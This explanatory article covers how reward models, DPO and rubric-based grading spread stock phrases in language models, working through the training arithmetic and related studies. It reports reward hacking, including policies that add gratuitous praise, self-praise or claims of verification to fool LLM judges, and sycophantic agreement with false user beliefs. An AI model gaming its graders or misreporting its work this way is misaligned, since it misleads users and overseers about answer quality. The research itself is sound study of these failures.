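# Stock phrases that reward models favor: flattering openers, hedges, disclaimers and claims of having checked

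## What stock phrases are and how training spreads them

Stock phrases are wordings that a language model attaches to its answers largely regardless of what the answers contain. Users of chat assistants such as ChatGPT meet them daily, as praise for the question, a warning to see a professional or a hope that the answer was useful. Many researchers trace them to the stage of training in which developers reward a model for answers that people, or other models, judge to be better. Suppose that someone asks how long to boil an egg and receives this invented answer:

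> Great question! A large egg straight from the fridge needs about eleven minutes to boil hard, although times may vary. Please consult a doctor before making changes to your diet. I have double-checked this answer and it is correct. I hope this helps!

About a dozen of those words concern eggs. The rest fall into four kinds. "Great question!" is a flattering opener, which praises the user or the question at the start of an answer. "Although times may vary" is a hedge, which weakens a claim, and the advice to consult a doctor is a disclaimer, which gives a warning or limits responsibility. Hedges and disclaimers count as one kind here because both qualify the answer, but they do so in different ways, so evidence about hedges may not hold for disclaimers. "I have double-checked this answer and it is correct" is a claim of verification. "I hope this helps!" is a sign-off, which ends the answer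 politely.

The invented answer exaggerates only in putting so many stock phrases together. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses simulated users with written instructions that give them various dislikes. One objects to "Good question." and "Perfect!" at the beginning of an answer and to "I hope this helps!" at the end. In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture from his course on training models with human feedback, Nathan Lambert lists "As an AI language model…" and "Certainly!" among the marks of early chat models whose developers overdid this training.

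A phrase is stock to the extent that a model uses it regardless of content. "Consult a doctor" is sensible advice in response to a question about chest pain, but a stock phrase in response to one about eggs. A phrase informs a reader only to the extent that the model uses it more often in some circumstances than in others. If a model adds "I have double-checked this answer" to 90% of its correct answers and 90% of its wrong ones, the sentence gives a reader no more reason to trust the answer. A hedge that a model used only where it was likely to be wrong would not be a stock phrase.

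Studies often measure stock phrases together with several related, better-known habits. Length bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of content, and a two-word phrase adds little length. List-formatting bias is a preference for bullets or numbered points, which doesn't depend on any particular wording. Unlike a disclaimer, which accompanies an answer, a refusal withholds it. Agreeing with a user's false belief changes the answer's claims, but an opener like "Great question" can precede a direct correction.

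The last of these distinctions is the easiest to miss, because "sycophancy" covers both praise and agreement. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), a study of the surface features that reward models and LLM judges overvalue, defines sycophancy as excessive agreement with the user's framing. Yet its sample answer tells the user that they are "absolutely right to ask about exercise" and then calls the question insightful. A sycophancy score based on such answers combines agreement with praise, so it is a poor measure of the opener alone.

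### The training chain

After its first training, on a very large body of text, a language model can continue almost any document but has no settled way of answering questions. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps that usually follow. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers, written by people or by another model, and train the model to make those answers more probable. The model picks up whatever wording the examples share, including courtesies.

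Next, the fine-tuned model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a person, called a rater, marks one as better. Each entry in the resulting preference data contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. In this basic form, the data don't record why the rater preferred the chosen answer, whether for its facts, its tone or its opening line.

Developers then train a reward model on these pairs. It is often a copy of the fine-tuned model with an added layer that outputs a single number, the reward r. To connect rewards with choices, they commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons:

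P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ converts the difference between two answers' rewards into the probability that the first is chosen over the second. That probability is 50% if the rewards are equal, 73% if the first answer's reward is higher by 1, and 95% if it is higher by 3. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change any prediction, so a phrase "is worth 0.3" when an answer with the phrase scores 0.3 more than the same answer without it.

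Fitting a reward model to ratings cannot separate the features that caused raters to prefer an answer from those that merely occurred alongside them. If the better answers in a dataset tend to open with "Certainly!" because the stronger model that wrote them often opens that way, the reward model can improve its predictions by scoring "Certainly!" higher, even if no rater cared about the word. To test whether the phrase itself raises the score, researchers need minimal pairs, which are two versions of one answer that differ, as nearly as possible, only in the phrase.

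The last step trains the policy, which is the language model itself in its role as the thing under training. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes well-scored answers more probable and poorly scored ones less so. Left alone, this would drive the policy toward whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, usually the fine-tuned one:

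maximize: average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the starting model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's answers, where π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities the two models assign to an answer y. It is zero when the models agree and grows as they differ more. β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy's answers close to the kind the reward model scores accurately, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Lambert calls it the main tool used in practice against over-optimization, in which the reward model's scores keep rising without the answers serving users any better.

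In this setup, the model receives one reward for the whole answer. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPD Before RL* that a single score does not identify which decisions within a response earned it. Training therefore raises or lowers the probability of an opener along with that of the explanation that follows, depending on whether the explanation is good or bad. Over many samples, the effects of good and bad explanations on the opener tend to cancel, leaving the advantage that the phrase itself brings.

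A stock phrase is also easy to learn because the same words fit every prompt, while better content needs different words each time. Lambert suggests that reinforcement learning always optimizes the objective that is easiest to move, when discussing a case in which one reward signal overpowered the others. He offers this as an intuition, without measurements, but the first two words of an answer are among the easiest parts to change.

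Direct preference optimization, or DPO, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model. It trains the policy on the chosen and rejected answers directly, by minimizing

−log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

This is the same Bradley-Terry loss, with β times the log-ratio in place of the reward. The policy acts as its own reward model, and in theory it reaches the same optimum as reinforcement learning with the penalty. A bias in the preference data can therefore affect the policy without a separate reward model.

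### Grading by rubric

For open questions in fields such as medicine and science, where no program can check the answer, some developers now replace the reward model with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. An LLM judge, a language model prompted to compare or grade answers, decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it. Wang and colleagues compute the reward as

R = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

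Faults carry negative weights, so an answer with serious faults can score below zero. One sample question is about how the pH of water depends on temperature. The criteria shown include 10 points for stating that the pH of pure water changes with temperature, 9 for mentioning that the self-ionization of water absorbs heat, and 4 for noting that a pH value should come with the temperature of the measurement. If these three were the whole rubric, an answer that met only the first two would earn 19/23, or 0.83.

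Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a variant that gives credit for avoided faults and keeps every score between 0 and 1. They stress that a rubric is still a proxy, because training pushes the policy to pass the rubric as a particular judge applies it, and that judge makes mistakes. No criterion in the pH example rewards "Great question!", so a flattering opener isn't meant to earn anything there. But if an answer claims to report the temperature of measurement without giving it, a lenient judge might still mark that 4-point criterion as met, which would add 4/23, or about 0.17, to the score. Reward hacking means earning a higher score in this way, without the improvement that the score should measure.

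### How a slight preference becomes a habit

If a reward model adds 0.3 to an answer's score for containing a certain phrase, then by the Bradley-Terry formula that answer wins σ(0.3), or 57%, of comparisons with otherwise equal answers that lack the phrase. A rater would hardly notice such a small preference. If the fine-tuned model writes the phrase in 2% of its answers, only about 392 of 10,000 pairs have it in exactly one answer. The answer with the phrase wins about 225 of these comparisons and loses about 167.

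Leanings of roughly this size occur in preference data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one answer contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. Jargon is not a stock phrase, and the answers in those pairs also differed in other ways, so the figure indicates only the rough size of such leanings.

The effect on the policy follows from the penalized objective. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a short derivation. Fix a prompt and look for the probabilities π(y) that maximize

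Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

on condition that they add up to 1. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero gives log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + a constant, and therefore

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The optimal policy, π*, is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If two answers differ only in the phrase, and the phrase adds 0.3 to the reward, the rescaling cancels and training multiplies the odds of the answer with the phrase by exp(0.3/β). Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, used β = 0.1 to train an open chat model with DPO. At that value the multiplier is e^3, or about 20. Odds of 2 to 98 become about 40 to 98, so a phrase that appeared in 2% of answers would appear in about 29%.

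DPO gives the same result. If the phrase wins 57% of otherwise equal pairs in the data, the loss is smallest when β times the change in the phrase's log-odds equals 0.3. With β at 0.1, that is a rise of 3.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, study the same optimum because they want to know why trained models lose variety. They find that the spread of answers it covers depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and on the scale of the rewards relative to the starting probabilities. The same two things govern a stock phrase, as the calculation shows when β and the starting share vary and the bonus stays at 0.3:

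| β | Odds multiplied by | Share from a start of 0.1% | Share from a start of 2% | Share from a start of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 0.1% | 2.7% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.3% | 5.3% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 2.0% | 29% | 83% |
| 0.05 | 403 | 29% | 89% | 99% |

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 squares the multiplier. As β approaches zero, the share of answers with the phrase approaches 100%, because the highest-scoring answer to any prompt always contains it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that the pressure to collapse comes from maximizing expected reward, and that the penalty only opposes it.

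Real training only partly meets the assumptions behind these numbers. The calculation assumes that the bonus is the same for a question about eggs as for one about chest pain, and for good answers as for bad ones. A reward model scores the whole answer and may reward a phrase in one setting and penalize it in another. The calculation also assumes that training reaches the optimum, but actual runs end after a limited number of steps and may stop well short of it. Finally, it assumes that the starting model adds the phrase equally often to good and bad answers. The 29% therefore illustrates how large an effect a small bonus can have and is not a prediction of any particular model's behavior.

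Some recent runs use much weaker penalties. Wang and colleagues list a KL coefficient of 0.001 for their rubric training, and GX-Chen and colleagues give the same number on their project page as an example of a penalty so low that the optimum holds effectively one solution. Taken literally, a β of 0.001 would let a bonus of 0.003, enough to win 50.1% of pairs, raise the odds of a phrase twentyfold. But β has meaning only relative to the scale of the rewards, which differs between projects, so a coefficient a hundred times smaller doesn't by itself show that a run amplified phrases a hundred times more. With penalties this weak, the length of the run probably limits a phrase more than the penalty does.

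### Phrases that enter with the examples

A model can start using stock phrases before it is trained on any preference data. Before applying such data, Tunstall and colleagues at Hugging Face fine-tuned their model on UltraChat, 1.47 million dialogues generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. The model then prefaced its answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car. They treated this as a fault in the training examples and filtered them, which, with other cleaning, left about 200,000 dialogues.

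Preferences may still have contributed at an earlier stage, since GPT-3.5-Turbo had itself been trained on human feedback. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar problem at Meta. Most of the training data came from models, so phrases that one model overused could pass into the next. Meta's researchers found that "I'm sorry" and "I apologize" appeared too often in the data, and they corrected the proportion.

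The formula for the optimum shows that a phrase can be common in the finished model even if the reward model penalizes it. When two answers have the same reward, the penalized objective leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, a point the project page makes about the biases of starting models in general. Suppose that a phrase appears in 60% of answers after fine-tuning. If the reward model scores answers the same with or without the phrase, the rate stays at 60%. If it lowers the score by 0.1 for the phrase, and β is 0.1, the odds fall by a factor of e, and the phrase still appears in 36% of answers. Someone who saw only the finished model could easily conclude that the reward model favored the phrase. To find out whether it does, a developer has to compare the rates before and after the preference stage, or test the reward model on the phrase directly.

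Examples and rewards can also work together. In one of the training recipes that Wang and colleagues compare, a larger model was given the rubric and told to maximize the score when writing the fine-tuning answers. They suggest that those answers may have contained claims of meeting the requirements, that the smaller model learned to make such claims, and that reinforcement learning then strengthened them whenever the judge mistook a claim for evidence. They did not isolate this effect in an experiment, but it fits the arithmetic. At β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.3 raises a phrase from 0.1% to only 2%, but from 20% to 83%.

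It is still unclear why models overuse particular words. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a paper on the emphatic self-corrections that language models overuse, attributes them to marketing prose in web text and to raters' ranking of answers, and describes the ranking as probably decisive. In support, it cites work by Juzek and Ward on why models write "delve" and "intricate" so often. Juzek and Ward found no evidence that the architecture, the method of choosing words or the raw training text was responsible. Their comparison of models was consistent with an effect of human feedback, but they did not identify it as the cause.

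## Whose preference it is: raters, reward models or judges

When a chat model keeps opening its answers with "Great question!", the usual explanation is that the people who rated its training data liked to read it. Spelled out, that explanation makes four claims:

1. The phrase is commoner in chosen answers than in rejected ones.
2. Raters like the phrase itself.
3. The reward model gives an answer a higher score for containing the phrase.
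4. The trained policy therefore uses the phrase more often.

Raters' preferences are harder to observe than phrase counts, so people tend to infer the preferences from how often a phrase appears in the chosen and rejected answers of a public dataset, or in a model's output before and after training. This inference is unreliable because raters can be indifferent to a phrase that is more common in chosen answers, raises the reward model's score and becomes more frequent in the policy's answers.

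### How indifferent raters can produce a favored phrase

Suppose that every pair in a preference dataset contains one good answer and one poor one. The good answers open with praise 30% of the time and the poor ones 15%, perhaps because a stronger model with a habit of praising questions wrote most of the good ones. Raters ignore the praise and pick the good answer 80% of the time. If praise in one answer is independent of praise in the other, 1,000 pairs divide as follows:

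| Which answer opens with praise | Pairs | Pairs that the answer with praise wins |
|---|---|---|
| Only the good one | 255 | 204 |
| Only the poor one | 105 | 21 |
| Both or neither | 640 | no difference to compare |

Answers with praise are chosen more often, though not because of a liking for praise. They win 225 of the 360 pairs (62.5%) in which only one answer has praise. Praise opens 27% of all chosen answers and 18% of rejected ones.

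The bonus for praise that a reward model learns from these data depends on how well it detects quality. If it always identified the good answer, the opener would not improve its predictions, and training would leave the bonus at zero. If it could not detect quality at all, its best prediction would be that the answer with praise wins 62.5% of the time, a bonus of ln(0.625/0.375), or 0.51. If it identifies the good answer in three pairs out of four, with errors unrelated to praise, the best-fitting bonus is about 0.42, because praise is then a cue to quality that the model cannot fully detect in other ways.

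At β = 0.1, the formula for the optimal policy turns a bonus of 0.42 into a multiplier of exp(4.2), or about 67. If 30% of the policy's good answers opened with praise before training, 97% would afterwards. Praise would spread somewhat even without a bonus. If half of the policy's answers were good and half poor, 22.5% of all its answers would open with praise. Once it learned to write only good answers, 30% would.

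The effect of removing a habit depends on where the habit came from. A model that stops praising users will lose some of their approval if they enjoy the praise, but users lose nothing if the reward model only used praise as a cue. Counts can also mislead in the opposite direction, by hiding a real preference. Raters may like an opener that still appears more often in rejected answers because weak models use it most.

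### Changing the phrase and nothing else

Minimal pairs avoid this problem because the two versions of an answer differ only in the phrase. A program can delete fixed wording such as "I hope this helps!" and leave the rest intact. Changing a warm tone or a hedge inside a sentence requires rewriting, and researchers usually use a language model for this, which tends to change other things as well.

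Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, showed how much such side effects can distort a measurement. They tested whether a reward model scores film reviews differently when they start with a vowel, which should make no difference. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite each one to start with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos without being asked. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after rewriting, as if the initial vowel had lowered the score by 2 points.

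Their remedy is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o turns the rewritten review back into one that starts with a vowel, and the researchers compare the two rewrites with each other, leaving the original out. Neither rewrite has typos. The second also scored −5.6, which puts the effect of the vowel at zero. For an answer that contains a phrase, the estimated effect of the phrase is

R(rewrite with the phrase put back) − R(rewrite without the phrase)

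where R is the reward. For an answer that lacks the phrase, the rewriter adds it first and then removes it, and the researchers again compare the two rewrites. They average these differences over many answers. As they put typos into more of the words, both simpler methods drifted further from zero: comparing the average scores of the two groups of reviews, and comparing originals with single rewrites. The estimate from double rewriting stayed close to zero.

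Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives unbiased estimates if the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and add to the reward without interacting with the feature under test. With stock phrases, the side effects may not be equal. A model told to add praise might make the whole answer warmer, while one told to remove praise might only delete a sentence. The researchers also distinguish the average effect among answers that originally had the feature from the average among answers that lacked it, because the two can differ substantially. They are likely to differ for disclaimers, since deleting "consult a doctor" from answers that include it, many of them about symptoms, is a different change from adding it to answers about eggs.

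When Reber and colleagues tested several leading reward models, comparing averages gave much larger estimates of length's effect than double rewriting did. They suggest that the reported length bias of reward models may be mainly an artifact of comparing averages. Their method measures only the reward, and they leave open how far a reward model's sensitivity carries over to the policy trained with it.

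### People, reward models and judges on the same answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting to create pairs of answers, and had people, reward models and LLM judges compare the same pairs. They tested five features: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For each feature, they had GPT-4o write two answers to each of 100 questions, one with more of the feature and one with less. Questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The vagueness questions were about research on language processing.

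Three people judged each pair of answers, and the majority decided. The researchers themselves judged vagueness, which required expertise, and online participants in the United States and Britain judged the rest. Four open reward models, all trained on the same Skywork preference dataset, scored the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet served as LLM judges.

In the study, skew is the share of pairs in which a grader favors the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which a model's choice differs from the human majority's. Two graders can have the same skew and still disagree. For example, if people and a reward model each favored the longer version in half of the pairs, they could disagree about every pair.

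Across all five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how strongly differences in each feature correlated with which of two answers was chosen. The mean correlation was +0.36 for reward-model choices and −0.12 for human ones, so reward models tended to prefer the exaggerated features, while people slightly disfavored them.

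The gap between reward models and people varied widely by feature. Reward models favored the list version in 89.5% of pairs, but people favored it about as often, and their preferences conflicted in only 12.6% of pairs. Reward models favored the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. They favored the version with jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people, so they did not favor jargon overall but penalized it much less than people did.

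Length is a real case close to the invented example. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tabulated about 50,000 comparisons by Chatbot Arena users, in which chosen answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o lengthen an answer and change nothing else, people mostly preferred the shorter version, while the reward models still tended to favor the longer one. Arena users probably chose longer answers for what the extra words contained, though the comparison is loose because the two studies had different raters and answers. Jargon shows a similar gap within one study. Answers with jargon won slightly more than half of the training pairs that differed in it, but only 20.9% of comparisons when the rewriting targeted jargon alone.

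LLM judges favored the more sycophantic version in about 75–85% of pairs, while people favored it in about 50% and reward models in slightly fewer. A developer who replaced human raters with such judges could therefore introduce a bias toward sycophancy that the raters did not have.

The human figure of 50% for sycophancy comes from raters who agreed with each other about as often as chance would produce. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. For sycophancy it was 74.1%, after they dropped 15 pairs with ties or three-way splits. Three people tossing coins would average 75%. The raters may have been indifferent, or about half may have liked agreeable answers and half disliked them. Either way, the majority verdict on a given pair was close to chance, and any grader would conflict with a random verdict about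 half the time. The reward models' 40.6% conflict with people on sycophancy is therefore weak evidence about the reward models. This problem doesn't affect the LLM judges' skew, which depends only on their own choices.

These pairs also mix praise with agreement. The instruction for the agreeable version told GPT-4o to validate the user's perspective and mirror their language. For the question about modern art, it could do that just by agreeing that modern art is lazy. A plain factual answer that opens with "Great question!" might get a different result.

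Zhang and colleagues tested one kind of stock opener by itself, which promises help but contains no praise (for example, "Sure, here are five countries that start with the letter 'S'"). They collected 200 answers with such openers from open chat models, removed the opener from each, and had seven graders compare the two versions. With ties counted as half, a grader with no preference would favor the version with the opener in 50% of pairs.

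| Grader | How it grades | Favored the version with the opener |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | LLM judge | 88.75% |
| Skywork-Critic | critic model that writes its verdict | 85% |
| FsfairX | reward model | 59.5% |
| Pairwise-model | compares two answers directly | 47.75% |
| OffsetBias | reward model | 30.5% |
| ArmoRM | reward model with several separate scores | 28.5% |
| Zephyr | DPO-trained policy as its own reward model | 21% |

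With 200 pairs, chance alone could move a figure by about 7 points, far less than the spread in the table. Both models that grade by writing a verdict strongly favored the opener, and three of the others clearly penalized it. OffsetBias is FsfairX after further training on data that other researchers had designed to remove different biases, so training against other biases can reverse a model's preference about an opener as a side effect.

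No people judged these minimal pairs. In the Arena data, affirmative openers appeared in 7.3% of the answers that users chose and 6.5% of those they rejected, but differences in answer quality could easily produce that gap. In UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored the answers, openers appeared in 10.9% of chosen answers and 11.7% of rejected ones, although GPT-4 Turbo strongly favored the opener in minimal pairs. The two GPT-4 versions were given different instructions, which may account for some of this difference. The answers with openers may also have been worse in other respects. Zephyr, which was trained on UltraFeedback, favored the opener least of all.

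### Wording that people do reward

LLM judges do not always favor a phrase more than people do. The construction "X rather than Y" has become far more frequent in research papers since 2019. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of this increase in four open preference datasets. They estimated how much the phrase changed an answer's odds of being preferred, after adjusting for length. The table also includes their results for "instead of", which has a similar function.

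| Dataset | Who compared the answers | Odds ratio, "rather than" | Odds ratio, "instead of" |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | people | 1.37 | 1.23 |
| HelpSteer3 | people | 1.24 | 1.31 |
| Tülu 3 | GPT-4o | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and one of 1.37 would raise a 50% chance of winning to 58%. People rewarded "rather than" more consistently than LLM judges did, but the judges rewarded sycophancy more consistently. The judges did reward another contrast, "not only … but", which raised the odds of winning in all four datasets.

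These figures come from different answers, and those with "rather than" may be better argued in ways that length does not capture. To isolate the phrase's effect, Zamaraeva and colleagues took 424 sentences from research papers, deleted the clause that began with "rather than", and scored both versions with four open reward models. All four scored the full sentence higher, by 0.83 to 2.46 points on average. Because the clause also adds words and content, the researchers made a third version that replaced it with a clause of the same length without any contrast. That version produced 54% to 70% of the gain, and the original still scored 0.26 to 1.13 points higher on average.

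All four models come from one family, Skywork, and scored scientific prose, whereas the preference datasets consist of general assistant tasks. In sentences from 2019, only two of the four clearly scored the original above the version with the replacement clause. The test shows that these reward models score contrastive clauses higher than length alone explains. But because it used only one replacement clause per sentence, it can't show whether the difference comes from the "rather than" wording or from the content of the clauses.

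Readers may reward a phrase when they see it once but dislike it when they see it often. Zamaraeva and colleagues estimate that about half of the 2026 papers contain a use of the phrase that annoys a given annotator, although each annotator found only about one use in ten annoying. In three of the four reward models, the clause earned more reward in the uses that one annotator found annoying than in the uses that annotator accepted, but the second annotator's labels showed no such difference. The researchers conjecture that pairwise comparison is part of the problem. A phrase like "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism" can seem careful in a single answer, and a rater who sees one pair at a time doesn't have to read it over and over. The same could be true of "Great question!", which a rater may like in one answer but a daily user may tire of within a week.

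Raters' taste can also be tested with single words. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) lists 21 words whose frequency in scientific writing rose sharply between 2020 and 2024. "Delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) then compared versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 from before and after training on instructions and preferences. Each version continued 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The verb "underscore" occurred 4.3 times per million words in the earlier version's text and 124.9 times in the later version's, a 29-fold increase.

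Preference training is only one of the differences between the two versions, so Juzek and Ward also ran an experiment with people. For each of 50 abstracts, they had the later version of Llama write 500 new ones from the same keywords. They scored the new abstracts by how many of the favored words each contained, and paired high-scoring abstracts with low-scoring ones of nearly equal length. They left out abstracts with notorious words such as "delve", because a backlash against those words might have affected the result. The 400 participants came from countries in Africa and Southeast Asia, to resemble the workers technology companies often recruit as raters.

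Juzek and Ward excluded inattentive and hurried participants, which left 4,039 ratings of 30 pairs of abstracts. Participants preferred the abstract with more of the favored words in 52.4% of these ratings. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large in so many ratings, but the preference is slight. In the Bradley-Terry model, it corresponds to a reward difference of 0.096 for all of an abstract's favored words together. Llama also wrote the two abstracts in each pair separately, so they differed in more than these words, and the preferred one may have been better in some other way.

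### From a biased score to a habit

A reward model can learn a preference from few examples. Zhang and colleagues took a preference dataset, deleted every pair in which an answer contained a list, and trained a reward model on the rest. In minimal pairs, it favored lists 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the chosen answer had a list and the rejected answer was a version without one. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, at most about 100 pairs, the figure rose to 71.5%, and at 0.7% it reached 77.5%. For bold type, adding 0.7% raised the figure from 57.5% to 88%. A stock phrase is as regular a pattern as a list or bold type, so a few hundred pairs from one unusual source might be enough to make a reward model favor a phrase in a way that most raters would not endorse.

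Policies trained with the reward models also picked up these leanings. Zhang and colleagues trained a Llama 3 chat model by DPO, with β at 0.1, using reward models to rank its answers. Every resulting model used more lists and bold type than the starting model, even when the reward model had seen none of the added pairs and was nearly neutral on lists. One possible reason is that good answers already contained more of these features, as in the invented example.

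Training in rounds strengthened the bias. In each round, the policy wrote new answers, the reward model ranked them, and the next round penalized departures from the updated policy. After one round on 20,000 pairs, the bias was about as strong as after a single pass on 60,000, and later rounds increased it. The formula for the optimal policy suggests why. Each round can multiply the odds of a phrase by exp(bonus/β), so three full rounds at β = 0.1 act like one at 0.033. The slight preference that Juzek and Ward measured would then multiply the odds by 2.6 in one round and by 18 in three. The three-round figure is closer to the 29-fold rise of "underscore", although the measured preference covers many words at once.

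Models do not always use a phrase more after training on preference data that favor it. Zamaraeva and colleagues had three successive versions of Tülu 3 8B, an open model, write research papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. The Tülu 3 preference data slightly favor "rather than", with an odds ratio of 1.09. Yet among 46 papers based on titles from 2026, the phrase appeared in 11 before preference training, 12 after it and 13 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Its rate per 1,000 words fell from 0.44 to 0.21. The papers were short and there was only one sample per stage, so the comparison could have missed a small increase. Two commercial models, GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6-sol, used the phrase in every paper they wrote. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that such models' preference data and training objectives are the cause, but their evidence is indirect.

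Instructions can also change how often a phrase appears in a preference dataset, before any rater or judge grades the answers. When the makers of UltraFeedback generated its answers, they gave the models a randomly drawn principle, such as helpfulness or honesty. Zamaraeva and colleagues used this random assignment to compare the principles' effects. They found that the honesty principle raised the odds of "rather than" by 15% and lowered those of "not only … but" by 32%, compared with helpfulness.

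## Praise at the start and courtesies at the end

By opening with "Great question!", a model can tell readers that their question was a good one and encourage them. How much readers learn from the praise depends on how often the model uses it. Suppose one question in twenty is unusually good. If a model praises all of those and a tenth of the others, a praised question has about a 34% chance of being unusually good. If it praises every question, that chance stays at 5%, and readers learn nothing about the quality of their question.

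Praising a question works best when the question deserves it. Someone who asks whether eggs take longer to boil in the mountains has noticed something most recipes leave out, so the praise is accurate. But explaining that eggs need longer there because water boils at a lower temperature already shows why the question mattered. The praise adds little unless it comes with a reason.

An anxious beginner may need encouragement more than information. Someone who fears that a question is stupid may be readier to ask the next one after some praise, but only as long as they don't know that everyone gets the same praise. A specific remark such as "Most people confuse these two settings, because the menus give them the same name" is also reassuring, and remarks like it stay reassuring when heard often because each one fits only certain questions. This is reasoning about readers, and an experiment with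 beginners could overturn it.

### Praise of the user and agreement with the user

Evidence about flattering openers is hard to find partly because "sycophancy" covers both flattering users and agreeing with them. An Anthropic post on models that tamper with their own rewards gives both "what a great question!" and sympathy for the user's political views as examples of sycophancy. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* also reports that earlier ChatGPT models praised users too much and sometimes told them they were right when they were wrong.

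Suppose a user asks, "A fresh egg floats in water, doesn't it?" The reply "Great question! No, a fresh egg sinks" praises the user without agreeing, and deleting "Great question!" would lose no information. The reply "Yes, floating shows that it's fresh" agrees without praising. It could lead the user to eat a bad egg, and deleting words wouldn't correct it. A grader could easily like praise and dislike agreement, or the reverse. The pairs of replies in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* mix the two, so they can't show whether a grader treats them differently.

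### Praise for the question and for the answer

*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) reports a purer case of praise. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open language model, on just over 5,000 examples, using a bank of over 10,000 rubrics written by people, language models or both. Many of the tasks were creative or emotional, such as telling a story in a plain voice.

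In the early stages of reinforcement learning, which concentrated on a few capabilities, the policy quickly found ways to raise its score without improving its answers. The researchers examined answers with abnormally high rewards, sorted the recurring tricks into categories, and built a filter against two of them. The first, "prefatory sycophancy", is gratuitous praise of the user's prompt, such as "This is a great question". The second, "laudatory self-evaluation", is praise of the answer within the answer itself, such as "The following content is a well-structured and comprehensive response." This self-praise is often a note added to the answer, though it can also come before it.

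Huang and colleagues give no rates for either habit and do not identify the criteria that the policy exploited, but they describe creative and empathetic tasks as especially vulnerable. One of the three criteria in their rubric for such tasks is whether the answer establishes a genuine and empathetic connection. A judge might count praise as connection, even though formulaic answers are deficient under the same rubric. But an answer with a very high reward may have earned it in other ways, so the claim that the judge rewards praise remains an inference.

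The filter is itself a prompt for a language model, which works through an answer in steps:

1. It isolates the first sentence, which ends at the first period, question mark, exclamation mark or line break.
2. It records opening praise if that sentence is about the user's question and praises it with a word such as "good", "interesting" or "important". "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" doesn't count, because it praises the field.
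3. It searches the whole text for self-praise in three forms: a sentence that calls "this response" something favorable, a note that vouches for the answer's completeness, structure or sources, and a favorable remark attached to a label in bold type.

An answer with either feature scores zero, whatever its other merits. If a good answer would earn 0.8 without praise, then at β = 0.1 the formula for the optimal policy cuts the odds of the version with praise by a factor of e^8, or about 3,000.

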